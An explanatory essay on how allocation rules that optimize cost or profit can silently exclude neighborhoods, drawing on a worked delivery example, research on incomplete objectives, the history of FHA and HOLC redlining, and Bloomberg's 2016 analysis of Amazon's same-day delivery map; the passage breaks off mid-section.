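# Objectives that silently omit distributional constraints in allocation systems

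## How an allocation rule can leave a neighborhood out without saying so

An allocation system is a rule, run by people or by software, that decides who receives a limited good or service. Hospital committees use one to pick patients for a scarce treatment, banks use one to score loan applications, and a retailer's software may use one to choose which neighborhoods to deliver to. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) concentrates on goods that a society has decided not to leave to the market, such as donor organs and housing for homeless people. Private firms face much the same design problem, but a firm may turn a customer away simply because serving that customer loses money.

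The objective of an allocation system is the quantity its designers tell it to maximize or minimize, such as cost, profit, or the number of people reached. A distributional constraint is a requirement that every acceptable plan must meet on how benefits or burdens fall across people or places, such as "Every district must have a clinic within five miles." The objective ranks the plans that meet the constraints, so there is normally a best plan unless the constraints rule out all of them.

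*Maximizing coverage while ensuring fairness* (Asudeh, Berger-Wolf and colleagues, 2020) includes a small example of how much a constraint can change the best choice. Ten points are joined by 18 lines in three colors, and the task is to choose three points that touch as many lines as possible. The best choice touches 11 lines. If the lines touched must include equal numbers of each color, the most that three points can touch is six, and they are three other points. The researchers also prove that in the general version of the problem, it can be computationally hard even to determine whether any choice meets the requirement.

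Specification means turning what people want from a system into its objective, constraints and data. Das lists four questions that any allocation system should answer: what counts as a desirable outcome, how different people would fare under each possible allocation, which allocation gives the best overall result within the limits that justice sets, and what incentives, manipulation or long-run harm the system will produce. Optimization software addresses only the third question and treats the others as settled. Das says engineers usually start by optimizing whatever objective function is available, but the central issue in allocating scarce social goods is who gets priority and why. Institutions have chosen conflicting distributional values, whether or not anybody wrote them into a formula: most American homelessness agencies rank people by need, while wartime medical triage ranks them by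 how much treatment would improve their chances.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature, as a ZIP code can about race. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that location deserves special attention because it correlates with several legally protected characteristics, including race and national origin, while designers tend to treat it as a neutral technical input. Redlining, the practice of refusing credit or services to certain neighborhoods or offering them on worse terms, is a large part of the history behind this correlation in American cities. A system that uses location can therefore sort people by race even if its data doesn't include race.

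### A delivery firm and six zones

Suppose a delivery firm is deciding which of six zones to serve, each with 10,000 residents. The firm earns $3.90 per order, minus the cost of delivering it. Its objective is to maximize total daily earnings across the zones it serves.

| Zone | Daily orders if served | Cost per order | Daily gain or loss | Black residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | $3.00 | +$450 | 10% |
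| B | 450 | $3.20 | +$315 | 10% |
| C | 400 | $3.40 | +$200 | 20% |
| D | 300 | $3.80 | +$30 | 20% |
| E | 250 | $4.00 | −$25 | 80% |
| F | 200 | $4.20 | −$60 | 90% |

The firm serves A to D and earns $995 a day. Adding E and F would reduce that to $910, so no plan earns more than the current one.

The six zones have 23,000 Black residents. The service reaches the 6,000 who live in A to D, or 26 percent, and 34,000 of the 37,000 other residents, or 92 percent. The firm's data does not include race, and nobody at the firm may ever have thought about it. If the last column of the table were reversed, so that A was 90 percent Black and F 10 percent, the software would return the same plan, which would then cover 91 percent of Black residents. The whole gap arises because Black residents are concentrated in the zones where delivery is expensive.

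Replacing profit with a more generous objective would not necessarily help. Suppose the firm had vans for four zones and wanted to deliver as many orders as it could. It would again choose A to D, which account for 1,650 of the 2,100 possible orders. If it wanted to reach as many residents as possible, any four zones would tie, so it could still choose A to D. Asudeh and colleagues argue more generally that maximizing the number of people covered, with no further condition, can perpetuate past discrimination. They cite Amazon's same-day delivery and New York's bike-share network, which left out many low-income neighborhoods and communities of color.

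Zone boundaries also affect who is served. Suppose the firm's analysts had drawn D and E as a single zone. The combined zone gains $5 a day, so the firm serves it and leaves out only F. Earnings fall to $970, and coverage of Black residents rises from 26 percent to 61 percent. Geographers call this sensitivity to boundaries the modifiable areal unit problem, and Saxena and colleagues warn that a system can look fair under one set of boundaries and unfair under another. Somebody in the firm drew those lines, probably for routing or convenience, but drawing them was still a distributional decision.

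### Why nobody wrote the constraint down

The firm's plan contains no requirement about who must have service. Either nobody considered the question, somebody assumed it would take care of itself, or somebody considered it and left it unwritten. Economists and lawyers have studied the same gap in contracts for decades, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their findings to the objectives that people give to AI systems. The paper gives the example of a contract for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday, for $200. The contract looks complete, but it has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

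Many gaps are oversights. People cannot foresee every circumstance that affects the value of an agreement, a limit economists call bounded rationality. At the delivery firm, the analysts had a spreadsheet of orders and costs, and nobody asked who lives in E.

The omission is harder to spot when someone assumes the matter will take care of itself, because that person holds the value but hasn't written it down. A manager at the firm might want the whole city to have the service and suppose that growth will get it there, or that a firm chasing customers will end up serving everybody. In contracts between people, relying on unwritten terms is often reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that law and custom supply implied terms, so a buyer of peas need not specify that they should be edible. A dispatcher who grew up in the city might also supply an implied term, by asking why a neighborhood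 gets no service. An optimizer works from its objective, constraints and data, so an implied term affects its decisions only if someone includes it in one of these.

People also leave values out of the specification that they have discussed and endorsed. The contract literature gives several reasons. Drafting takes effort, and some conditions are hard to describe clearly or too expensive to verify. The parties may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or expect a court to fill the gap. Sometimes a party keeps quiet because raising the subject would hurt its interests.

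*Integrating Social Equity into Urban Transportation Planning* (Manaugh, Badami and El-Geneidy, 2015) reviews about 4,000 pages of long-range transport plans and supporting documents from 18 large metropolitan areas, 13 in the United States and five in Canada. Nearly all the plans included social equity goals, but in many cases planners had not turned these into clearly specified objectives, and they often had no suitable way to measure whether they were meeting them. Environmental goals fared better. For example, the American Public Transit Association's eight-page sustainability commitment mentions social responsibility, but all eight of its performance indicators concern the environment, resource use or waste. Manaugh and colleagues attribute this partly to measurement, because congestion and emissions are easier to count and to present to the public, and so displace goals that are harder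 to measure. They studied plans rather than results, so a city with a vague plan may still run its buses fairly.

An outsider cannot tell the three situations apart, because each yields the same $995 plan, but they call for different responses. If nobody considered the question, asking it may be enough, but asking again achieves little if managers already know who lives in E and F. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". That is true of objectives in general, but it is a poor excuse for any particular omission. The firm could not list everything its customers value, but it could have compared its service map with a census table.

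### How poor service keeps a zone unprofitable

So far the orders and costs in the table have been facts of nature. They are partly the firm's own doing.

In all six rows, the cost per order is $5.00 minus 0.4 cents for each daily order in the zone. The cost falls with volume because driving out to a street costs about the same for one parcel as for four. Chen, Ulmer and Thomas (2025), in *To Start Up a Start-Up*, call this the consolidation effect. If the same formula holds as a single zone's daily orders rise or fall, a zone breaks even at 275 orders a day. Zone D is 25 orders above that point and zone E is 25 below it.

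Suppose the fleet is stretched, so the vans go where orders are densest and the firm turns away some of D's customers. A few stop trying to order. Daily orders fall from 300 to 270, the cost per order rises to $3.92, and the firm loses two cents on every delivery in D. The software recommends dropping D, which is correct given the figures it has. Good service can also raise demand. If it lifted E from 250 orders a day to 300, E would match D's original figures, with a cost of $3.80 per order and a gain of $30 a day. The firm never finds out, because it does not serve E and so collects no new orders there to correct its forecast. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately gathering fresh data from neglected areas, and suggest that a firm may discover untapped demand by doing so.

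Chen and colleagues build this loop into a model of same-day delivery, in which a fleet accepts or refuses each request that comes in through the day. A region's service level is the share of its customers who are offered service. Every 30 days, the model raises expected demand in regions with a high service level and lowers it in regions with a low one. Most earlier research on the problem held demand fixed and maximized the results of a single day. Chen and colleagues note that this approach usually gives high-demand regions good service and less developed regions poor service, and that demand in the less developed regions shrinks once it responds to service.

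Chen and colleagues assume that demand responds to service but do not measure the response, although they cite research on word of mouth and customer satisfaction. A study of online purchases reported by Columbia Business School found that promising delivery a day sooner raised demand by 1.98 percent on average, about as much as a 3.14 percent price cut. That increase would give E five extra orders a day, but E needs 25 and F needs 75, so offering same-day instead of next-day delivery would do little to rescue either zone. The average may understate the effect in badly served places, because the same research found that customers mainly want the slow deliveries to improve, and because a refusal of service is a much stronger signal than a day's delay. Still, the loop explains why E is just short of breaking even much better than it explains F's position.

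A firm with a longer horizon would take the loop into account, but it would not necessarily serve everyone. In a simplified version with two regions, Chen and colleagues prove that the best long-run policy either splits resources equally or puts them all into one region, depending on how far demand can grow. Where the regions are similar and each has a ceiling on demand, the firm does best by investing in both, even if one starts small. Where growth has no ceiling, concentrating on the region that starts strong may earn more. In their simulations, conveniently located regions also have an advantage, and they find that prioritizing some regions can raise revenue while leaving demand very unbalanced at the end. A longer horizon would help E if E has room to grow, but the firm would still be pursuing the same objective.

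### What happens to the things an objective omits

The six-zone case is only an example, and different numbers could change the result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask more generally what optimization does to the things people value when the objective includes only some of them.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s_1, ..., s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. A continuous utility function U(s) measures how good the state is, and more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i. The designer cannot write down all of U, and gives the machine an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, with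 J smaller than L. They call this objective a proxy utility function, but the term "incomplete objective" avoids confusion with proxies such as ZIP codes. The machine then moves the world through feasible states, raising the incomplete objective toward its highest feasible value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down at some state, every omitted attribute in that state is at its minimum, b_k.

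The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process has settled while some omitted attribute k is still above its minimum. Lowering k slightly frees some resources, because a higher level of any attribute requires more resources. Those resources can be used to slightly increase some attribute j that the objective does include. The new state is feasible, and the objective is higher, since it depends on j and not on k. So the earlier state was not the best available, which contradicts the assumption that the process had settled there. This can happen without malice or mistake, because resources that go to an omitted attribute do nothing to raise the objective.

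Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not be disastrous, and their second theorem states when it is. The condition is compactness, which means that for any level of utility u, the states that are allowed by the cost function (ignoring the minimums b_i) and at least as good as u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that the cost function rules out or that is worse than u. Compactness holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete objective eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Intuitively, this happens because of diminishing returns, since further gains in the included attributes are worth less and less while further losses in the omitted ones do more and more harm.

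That proviso about how far an attribute can fall matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where utility is x + y, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The objective includes only x, so optimization ends with y at zero and x at about 4.25, for a total utility of 4.25. That is a loss if people started at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, but a gain if they started at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4. Either way, it is well short of the 6.64 they could have had, though the loss is limited because y can't fall below zero. Neth also objects that compactness seems too strict because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

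Neth's replacement condition is easier to apply. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one, then optimizing the incomplete objective will make things worse in the long run than they are now.

The theorem applies only partly to the delivery firm. Service to E and F is an omitted attribute, and it sits at its minimum of zero, as the theorem predicts. But service to A is also an omitted attribute, because the objective counts dollars and has no term for the well-being of anyone in A, and A gets excellent service. The theorem assumes that cutting an omitted attribute always frees resources for the objective, whereas cutting service to A would free some vans but lose $450 a day. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one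 referee raised this problem, objecting that the assumptions that everything strictly increases "are doing a lot of work" and that the setting is too restricted to apply directly to real reinforcement-learning problems. The same referee restated the theorem more modestly, saying that if moving in some direction makes more of the objective available elsewhere, an optimizer will go as far as it can in that direction. That describes withdrawing from E and F, but not from A. For allocation, the result therefore bears on people whose service competes with the objective, and gives no reason to worry about people whose service pays for itself.

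The theorem also doesn't establish that the firm has done harm compared with doing nothing. Before the launch, none of the six zones had the service. Now 40,000 people have it, and zones E and F still don't. Neth's condition cannot hold for service to E, because that service was at its minimum from the start. It could easily hold for a firm that withdraws from a neighborhood it already serves. Both theorems concern the long run and give no estimate of how soon the damage occurs.

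The objectives also don't account for who loses. The link between the omitted attributes and race comes from the city's history, shown in the last column of the table, and not from the mathematics.

Engineers do build systems for specific tasks and test the objective before release, which led another referee to doubt the premise. But tests cover only what the testers thought to measure, and the delivery firm's software would pass a test of orders, costs and earnings.

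Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to let the machine pursue its objective only while holding every omitted attribute constant. This doesn't help with a new service, because it would hold E and F at zero. The second is to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to their cost. They prove that, under some further assumptions, each step improves the outcome. Neth replies that this requires measuring the attributes that people left out because they were hard to measure. That objection is weaker in the delivery case, because it is very easy to measure whether E has service.

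## What federal redlining did and what it left behind

In the six-zone example, the delivery firm's plan had a racial pattern because of where people already lived. Federal housing policy helped entrench that residential pattern in American cities. Congress created two agencies in 1933 and 1934 to repair a broken mortgage market. Officials at both shared the real estate industry's belief that Black neighbors lowered a house's value, but the two agencies helped very different people. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the difference to what Congress had asked each agency to do.

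The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) was a temporary rescue program that bought troubled mortgages from private lenders and gave the borrowers new loans on easier terms. Its mandate was to help people who were "in hard straits largely through no fault of their own". Between June 1933 and June 1936 it refinanced nearly one in five homeowners with a mortgage, about a million loans. After that it could make new loans only when it sold houses it had foreclosed on.

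The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a permanent agency founded in 1934, insured mortgages made by private lenders rather than lending money itself. In return, the lenders had to offer lower interest rates and longer terms than borrowers could usually get. Congress wanted the FHA to revive home building, which had fallen by 90 percent. It also wanted a sound public replacement for the private mortgage-guarantee industry, which had grown quickly in the 1920s and collapsed in the early 1930s. The National Housing Act therefore allowed the FHA to insure a mortgage only if the project was "economically sound", and left the agency to decide what that meant.

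HOLC's mandate was to serve a particular group of people, while the FHA's was to promote an activity and avoid a risk. Neither law authorized or encouraged its agency to reduce racial disparities.

### How the FHA turned soundness into neighborhood ratings

FHA officials assumed another general slump in house prices was inevitable and concentrated on two other dangers. A house had to secure its loan for as long as 25 years, during which the building might decay or the neighborhood might change. The FHA dealt with decay through construction standards and inspections, and neighborhood change by rating locations.

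Under the Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* (1938), staff scored each application on a list of weighted features. On the grid for business borrowers, for example, they marked each feature from 1 to 5 or "Reject", and the examiner had to recommend refusal if there was a single "Reject", however good the other marks were. Location had its own list, on which "Protection from Adverse Influences" carried 20 points. Where a place had little or no such protection, the valuator "must not hesitate to make a reject rating".

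The Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* (1936) treated some groups of people as adverse influences, along with filling stations, billboards and stables. It instructed valuators to check for "incompatible racial and social groups" near a property and to predict whether those groups would move in. The stated reason was that a neighborhood needed to keep the same "social and racial classes" to remain stable. For new subdivisions, which the agency regarded as the best places to lend, it recommended deed restrictions prohibiting the occupancy of houses "except by the race for which they are intended". The 1938 edition extended the reasoning to schools, warning that a pleasant area would be less stable if its children had to share classrooms with "an incompatible racial element".

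Valuation staff then put the ratings on maps, which also marked "ineligible areas". A preliminary examiner compared each new application with these maps and could recommend rejection before anyone inspected the house. Applications from borderline locations had to go forward for a full review, but one from the middle of an ineligible area could fail on the address alone.

Loan records are better evidence of the racial rules' effect than the space those rules take up in the 1938 manual, since one reject mark could be enough to deny an application, however short the rule behind it. Some skeptics, including Edward Pinto, doubt that the rules mattered much. Pinto points out that the manual discusses racial factors on about one and a quarter of its more than 500 pages.

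### What the loan records show

The FHA destroyed its records of where it had insured loans, so Fishback, Rose and colleagues went to county land records, which document every mortgage on a property. They collected more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, three cities whose old records are online. The data include every loan that HOLC made there from 1933 to 1936 and every loan they could find that the FHA insured there from 1935 to early 1940. They mapped 97 to 98 percent of the loans. To learn who the borrowers were, they looked up names and addresses in the census and found matches for about 60 to 80 percent, depending on the city and agency.

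They then sorted the loans using HOLC's neighborhood grades. HOLC began surveying cities in 1935 and eventually mapped more than 200, grading neighborhoods from A (green) through B (blue) and C (yellow) to D (red).

| | Baltimore | Peoria | Greensboro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners living in D areas, 1940 | 23.4% | 29.8% | 18.6% |
| HOLC loans in D areas | 23.2% | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| FHA-insured loans in D areas | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
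| Black share of homeowners, 1930 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 22.9% |
| Black share of HOLC borrowers | 8.4% | 1.3% | 21.5% |
| FHA-insured loans to Black borrowers | 25 | 0 | 1 |

HOLC lent in red areas roughly in proportion to the number of homeowners there, except in Peoria, where it lent less. Its lending to Black homeowners was close to proportionate in two cities and well above that in Baltimore. The FHA almost entirely avoided both red areas and Black homeowners. The count of 25 Black borrowers with FHA-insured loans in Baltimore omits people the researchers could not find in the census, but adjusting for missing matches raises it to only about 32 of the 3,540 insured loans. The researchers estimate that the FHA reached about 2 percent of Black owner-occupants in Baltimore and 8 percent of white ones.

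Two Greensboro loans illustrate the difference. Hazel, a Black schoolteacher, got $2,300 from HOLC in 1935 to refinance her house on Julian Street, in an area that HOLC later colored red. John, an attorney, and his wife Pattie got an FHA-insured loan of $6,000 in 1938 to build a house on Walker Street, in a growing subdivision with racially restrictive deeds and city sewers, neither of which Julian Street had. Hazel still lost her house to foreclosure in 1940, and HOLC resold it, with a new loan, to a Black couple.

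The FHA's behavior predates the HOLC maps that many historians have blamed for it. The FHA began insuring loans in the three cities in the spring of 1935, and in 1935 and 1936 it made very few commitments in the areas that HOLC would later color red. HOLC finished its maps of those cities in 1937 and 1938. In Baltimore, the FHA insured more than 700 loans before even the first draft of the HOLC map, and their geographic pattern was much the same as that of the thousands that followed. The maps didn't guide HOLC's own lending either, since about 90 percent of it was complete before the mapping began.

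The FHA had its own information. In January 1935 it published a roughly 200-page study of Peoria that tabulated housing data for all 1,167 blocks in the city to test whether such data could help rate neighborhoods. In the agency's archive, the researchers also found a map of Greensboro with an unexplained red pencil line dividing the city roughly in half. Nearly all the loans the FHA insured there were on one side of the line.

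The FHA made some exceptions in Baltimore. In Morgan Park, a neighborhood near a historically Black college, 11 of the 26 Black homeowners had FHA-insured loans. Morgan Park had well-off residents and suburban-style houses. Its covenants barred white occupants, and its streets did not connect to those of the only neighborhood bordering it. These exceptions show that the FHA would insure Black borrowers in a prosperous neighborhood sealed off from white ones, but builders had put up almost no new housing of that kind for Black buyers anywhere.

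Three cities are a small sample, though national figures for HOLC point the same way. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, report that Black households held 4.5 percent of HOLC's mortgages in 1940, which matched their share of nonfarm homeowners, and 2.6 percent of all other lenders' mortgages. HOLC also charged everyone the same interest rate. This doesn't prove that HOLC treated Black applicants fairly, because the loan records don't include the people it turned away. Its lending could also only be proportionate to existing homeownership, because a family that had never been able to buy a house had nothing to refinance.

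### Savings and loans changed the terms instead

The risk the FHA worried about had some basis. Fishback, Rose and colleagues cite research finding that, in cities where white owners were hostile to Black neighbors, house values fell when a neighborhood's racial makeup changed. But the agency's response probably made the fall worse, because lenders watched where it would insure. In 1937, a Baltimore lender wrote that an FHA-insured mortgage on a block "gives us a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties". A refusal to insure one loan could therefore reduce credit well beyond that loan, much as poor service reduces demand in the delivery example.

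The FHA could have interpreted "economically sound" differently. Savings and loan associations, local lenders that had been the main source of long-term mortgages, lent to Black and white borrowers across a wide range of neighborhoods. Their leaders shared the FHA leaders' prejudices about property values, but where they saw more risk, they adjusted the down payment and the length of the loan. They believed this made a sound loan possible on almost any property.

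Suppose a lender fears that a $4,000 house will lose a quarter of its value. A $3,200 loan would then exceed the $3,000 the house could fetch, but a $2,400 loan would still be safe. The smaller loan doubles the down payment from $800 to $1,600. This burdens borrowers because of where they live, but a family with some savings can still buy the house. A reject rating leaves the same family with no insured loan on any terms.

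Fishback, Rose and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because the FHA was building a new national insurance system in the wake of the Great Depression. But the FHA already adjusted loan terms to some extent. The few loans it insured in Baltimore's red areas ran for about 13 years on average, compared with 18 in the yellow areas. Adjusting terms was a milder option than exclusion, but the FHA seldom used it in the places where most Black residents lived.

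### The dispute over lasting effects

It is harder to tell whether the red lines changed cities for decades afterward. The best-known estimates come from *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021), which uses censuses from 1910 to 2010 to compare strips a quarter of a mile deep on either side of the borders between adjacent grades in 149 mapped cities. People who live a few blocks apart have access to much the same jobs, buses and shops, so if their neighborhoods diverge after the 1930s, the grade is a possible cause.

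The two sides differed before HOLC drew its maps. In 1910 the Black share of residents was about 3 percentage points higher on the D side of a D–C border than on the C side, and by 1930 the gap was 6 or 7 points. HOLC's surveyors drew lines where they saw differences between neighborhoods, so a simple comparison across a border would attribute those earlier gaps to the maps.

Aaronson and colleagues deal with this in two ways. In the first, they lay a half-mile grid over each city and pick out grid lines that run through areas with a single grade, where HOLC could have drawn a border but didn't. They give the most weight to lines whose gaps from 1910 to 1930 looked most like those at real borders. If G(t) is the gap between the two sides in year t, the estimated effect is

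[G(t) − G(1930)] at real borders − [G(t) − G(1930)] at comparison lines.

At D–C borders, the estimate for the Black share of residents reaches 11.1 percentage points in 1970 and falls to 2 to 3 points from 1990 on. House values were about 16 percent lower on the D side than on the C side in 1930 and 27 percent lower by 1980, while the gap in house values at the comparison lines had closed by 1950.

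Much of the measured effect comes from changes at the comparison lines. The racial gap there was 5.3 points in 1930 and had disappeared by 1960, which accounts for nearly half of the 11.1-point effect. The homeownership estimate depends even more on the comparison lines. The homeownership gap at real D–C borders stayed at 3 to 4 points through 1980, so the estimated harm is mostly that this gap did not close as the one at the comparison lines did. The maps may have preserved a difference that would otherwise have faded, or the surveyors may have drawn their borders where differences were already likely to last.

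The second method is less exposed to this problem. Some borders probably existed only because a surveyor had to close off a shape on the map, and the researchers look for these by selecting the half of the real borders to which their statistical model gave the lowest probabilities. These D–C borders had essentially no racial gap in 1910, 1920 or 1930. The gap had reached 9.1 points by 1970 and fallen to 1.6 points by 2010.

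The borders between yellow and blue areas are also informative, because almost no Black residents lived on either side in 1930. A racial gap of about 4 points had opened by 1950, and it passed 8 by 1970. Homeownership gaps were larger and lasted longer there than at the red borders. Aaronson and colleagues call this "yellow-lining" and offer several possible explanations without settling on one.

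HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so the researchers also compared 27 mapped cities just above that size with 26 unmapped cities just below it. In 1930, the homeownership rate was 48 percent in the mapped cities and 46 percent in the unmapped ones. By 1980, it was 55 percent in the mapped cities and 58 percent in the unmapped ones. Cities just above a population of 25,000, where HOLC had no cutoff, show no similar relative decline. The decline at the 40,000 cutoff is harder to attribute to the FHA, which worked nationwide, but the finding rests on only 53 small cities.

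By one estimate, the federal redlining maps could account for 15 to 30 percent of the gaps in Black population share and homeownership between whole red and yellow neighborhoods from 1950 to 1980, and 40 percent of the gap in house values. Most of the difference between these neighborhoods would therefore have had other causes.

Cragun and Barnett (2025), in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, challenge the method of comparing across borders. They digitized 1940 census maps of Birmingham, Alabama, by hand so they could study individual city blocks. They then grouped nearby blocks with different grades and compared homeownership within each group. In 1940, households in the lower-graded blocks were already about 10 percentage points less likely to own their home than close neighbors one grade up. The maps were new and HOLC kept them for internal use, so they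 can hardly have caused a gap that large. Cragun and Barnett conclude that border comparisons based on modern data severely overstate the maps' effect. They are also wary of subtracting the old gap from the new one, because housing inequality may have grown everywhere for other reasons.

Their criticism is decisive against studies that look only at modern gaps, but weaker against Aaronson and colleagues, who documented the earlier gaps themselves and designed both methods to account for them. Birmingham may also be unusual. Across the 149 cities, the homeownership gap at these borders in 1930 was between 4 and 5 points, less than half the gap Cragun and Barnett found, although the two studies define neighbors differently.

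Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that the surveyors may have known things the census didn't record. If so, no comparison line chosen from census data can fully stand in for a real border. Using almost 300,000 addresses in nine of the ten largest cities, the researchers find that house prices in 1930 were 9 percent lower on the D side of a border than on the C side, and that the two sides diverged further over the following decade. The surveyors seem to have been good at spotting neighborhoods headed in different directions. Fishback and colleagues also estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in red areas. Most Black families lived deep inside districts that were poor enough to get a D on HOLC's other criteria, and 92 percent of homeowners in the red areas were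 white. The researchers stress that earlier discrimination in jobs, schools and housing had put Black families in those districts.

Researchers also disagree about how the maps could have influenced anyone if they were secret. A Chicago real estate official once wrote to the head of the survey program, hoping to "'borrow' a map from your portfolio when you are not looking". One side reads the letter as evidence that maps leaked, and the other as evidence that HOLC had a rule against sharing them.

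Both sides accept that the grades followed existing differences, that race influenced the grades, that the FHA steered credit away from low-rated neighborhoods, and that the divisions lasted. Gupta (2022), in *Coloring Inside the Lines*, generated large numbers of random alternative maps for 11 cities and boroughs and found that HOLC's actual borders still matched racial divisions in 2010 unusually well. This shows that the divisions persisted, but not why. Aaronson and colleagues concede that where FHA and HOLC borders coincide, their estimates combine the effects of both. In Chicago, the only city where a surviving FHA map allows a comparison, about 82 percent of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both maps.

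Researchers still disagree about how much the HOLC maps added. The results from the accidental borders and the small cities suggest that the maps added something, but the evidence that the FHA excluded Black neighborhoods in the 1930s is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of that exclusion's effects in 1980.

### How far the omission was silent

The soundness clause in the National Housing Act mentions neither race nor who should receive the insurance. In that respect, redlining fits the pattern of an objective that omits a distributional constraint. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) emphasizes that the same Congress and administration designed both programs within a year of each other, yet the program required to help distressed borrowers served Black homeowners, while the one required to ensure soundness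 did not.

The FHA then filled the gap with written rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's buyer of peas could rely on custom to supply the terms the contract left out. Custom supplied them here too, but in the real estate business of 1934 the custom was segregation. The industry's 1924 code of ethics, which Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues quote, forbade agents to bring into a neighborhood members of any race or nationality whose presence would hurt property values. Gunnar Myrdal, the Swedish economist who wrote *An American Dilemma* (1944), observed that the FHA "has taken over the policy of segregation used by private institutions". Leaving a term unwritten can therefore make a specification worse if the people who fill it in share a prejudice.

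Unlike the delivery firm, whose data had no column for race, the FHA asked its valuators to look for racial groups and predict where they would move. That makes redlining mainly a case of open discrimination under a neutral statute. Anyone could buy the 1938 manual containing the rule from the government for 30 cents. That edition changed "racial occupancy" in the 1936 edition to "occupancy" in one paragraph on deed restrictions, but it kept the instruction to look for incompatible racial groups. Applicants still had trouble finding out why they had been turned down. According to *Black Quotidian*, a history of African American newspapers, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People investigated for months before it obtained a copy of the manual, and the *Amsterdam News* then quoted the racial rules at length.

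Deleting the FHA's racial rules would probably not have opened the program to most Black families. The typical FHA borrower's house was worth more than about three-quarters of the owner-occupied homes in the city, and the borrower's income ranked similarly high. Congress had asked for new construction, and builders rarely built for Black buyers. In Baltimore, which had no block-by-block data until 1940, the FHA's lending was about as exclusive as in the other two cities. Fishback, Rose and colleagues suspect that FHA staff there judged neighborhoods by their rents, which the agency's chief housing economist had recommended as a substitute. An underwriter looking only for high rents, new houses and good incomes would have passed over many of the same streets. It is impossible to work out how many more the racial rules excluded, because the FHA applied all these tests together and later destroyed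 its neighborhood ratings.

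## Same-day delivery: which neighborhoods were left out, and why

Amazon's 2016 same-day delivery map left out large Black neighborhoods in several American cities. Amazon said race played no part in drawing the map, and the reporters who examined it found no evidence to the contrary. The case is close to a modern version of the underwriter who looks only for high rents and new houses.

In 2015, an Amazon Prime membership cost $99 a year, and its main benefit was free two-day shipping. That year Amazon began offering members free same-day delivery on orders over $35, first in 12 metropolitan areas and within a year in 27. David Ingold and Spencer Soper of Bloomberg published their analysis of the service on April 21, 2016.

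### How Bloomberg measured the gap

The investigation began by accident, according to Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016). In November 2015 the two journalists were working out how many people the new service could reach before Christmas. Ingold, who had reported from Chicago, noticed that it did not cover the city's South Side.

Amazon's website let shoppers check one ZIP code at a time, but the page's source code contained the full list, and Bloomberg's team copied it. The team got demographic data from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which estimates the racial makeup of small areas called block groups. They then used mapping software to calculate how much of each block group lay inside Amazon's same-day delivery area, and added up the results for each city.

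One Chicago block group, for example, had an estimated 3,315 residents, of whom 1,252 were white and 687 Black. If half its area fell inside the boundary and its residents were spread evenly, 626 white residents and about 344 Black residents would count as covered. Estimates for a single block group are rough (the count of Black residents has a margin of error of 389), but these errors matter much less in a citywide total.

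Nationally, 77.6 million people lived in ZIP codes with the service. GeekWire, a technology news site, and KING 5, a Seattle television station, summarized what Bloomberg found in the six cities it studied most closely.

| City | Where the service was missing | Black residents' access |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | Southern parts of the city | About half as likely as white residents to live in a covered area |
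| Chicago | Black areas of the South Side | About half as likely |
| Dallas | Not specified in the summaries | About half as likely |
| Washington | The mainly Black southeastern quadrant | About half as likely |
| New York | The Bronx and some majority-Black parts of Queens | Less likely |
| Boston | The three ZIP codes of Roxbury | Less likely |

In Atlanta, 96 percent of white residents had access. *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury* (Darrow, 2016) reports that in Chicago the service covered about 2.2 million people and excluded about half a million on the South Side. A manager who looked only at total coverage in Chicago would have considered the launch a success.

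Bloomberg counted residents, whereas Amazon was trying to reach Prime members. Both sides could be right, since the delivery area might have covered nearly all of a city's existing Prime members and still have missed half of the city's Black residents. Nobody outside the company could check, because Amazon refused to tell the reporters where its members and warehouses were.

### Amazon's reasons, and the hole in Boston

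Amazon told GeekWire that it considered the distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime members in an area, and whether its delivery partners could work there until 9 p.m. every day. These are reasonable criteria for a delivery company. Same-day parcels couldn't go through the Postal Service, as Brueck (2016) explained, so Amazon had to use its own drivers and local couriers. Two-day shipping was available in every residential ZIP code in the continental United States, partly because Amazon could hand those parcels to the Postal Service, which is legally required to serve the whole country. With its own same-day network, Amazon could choose which areas to serve.

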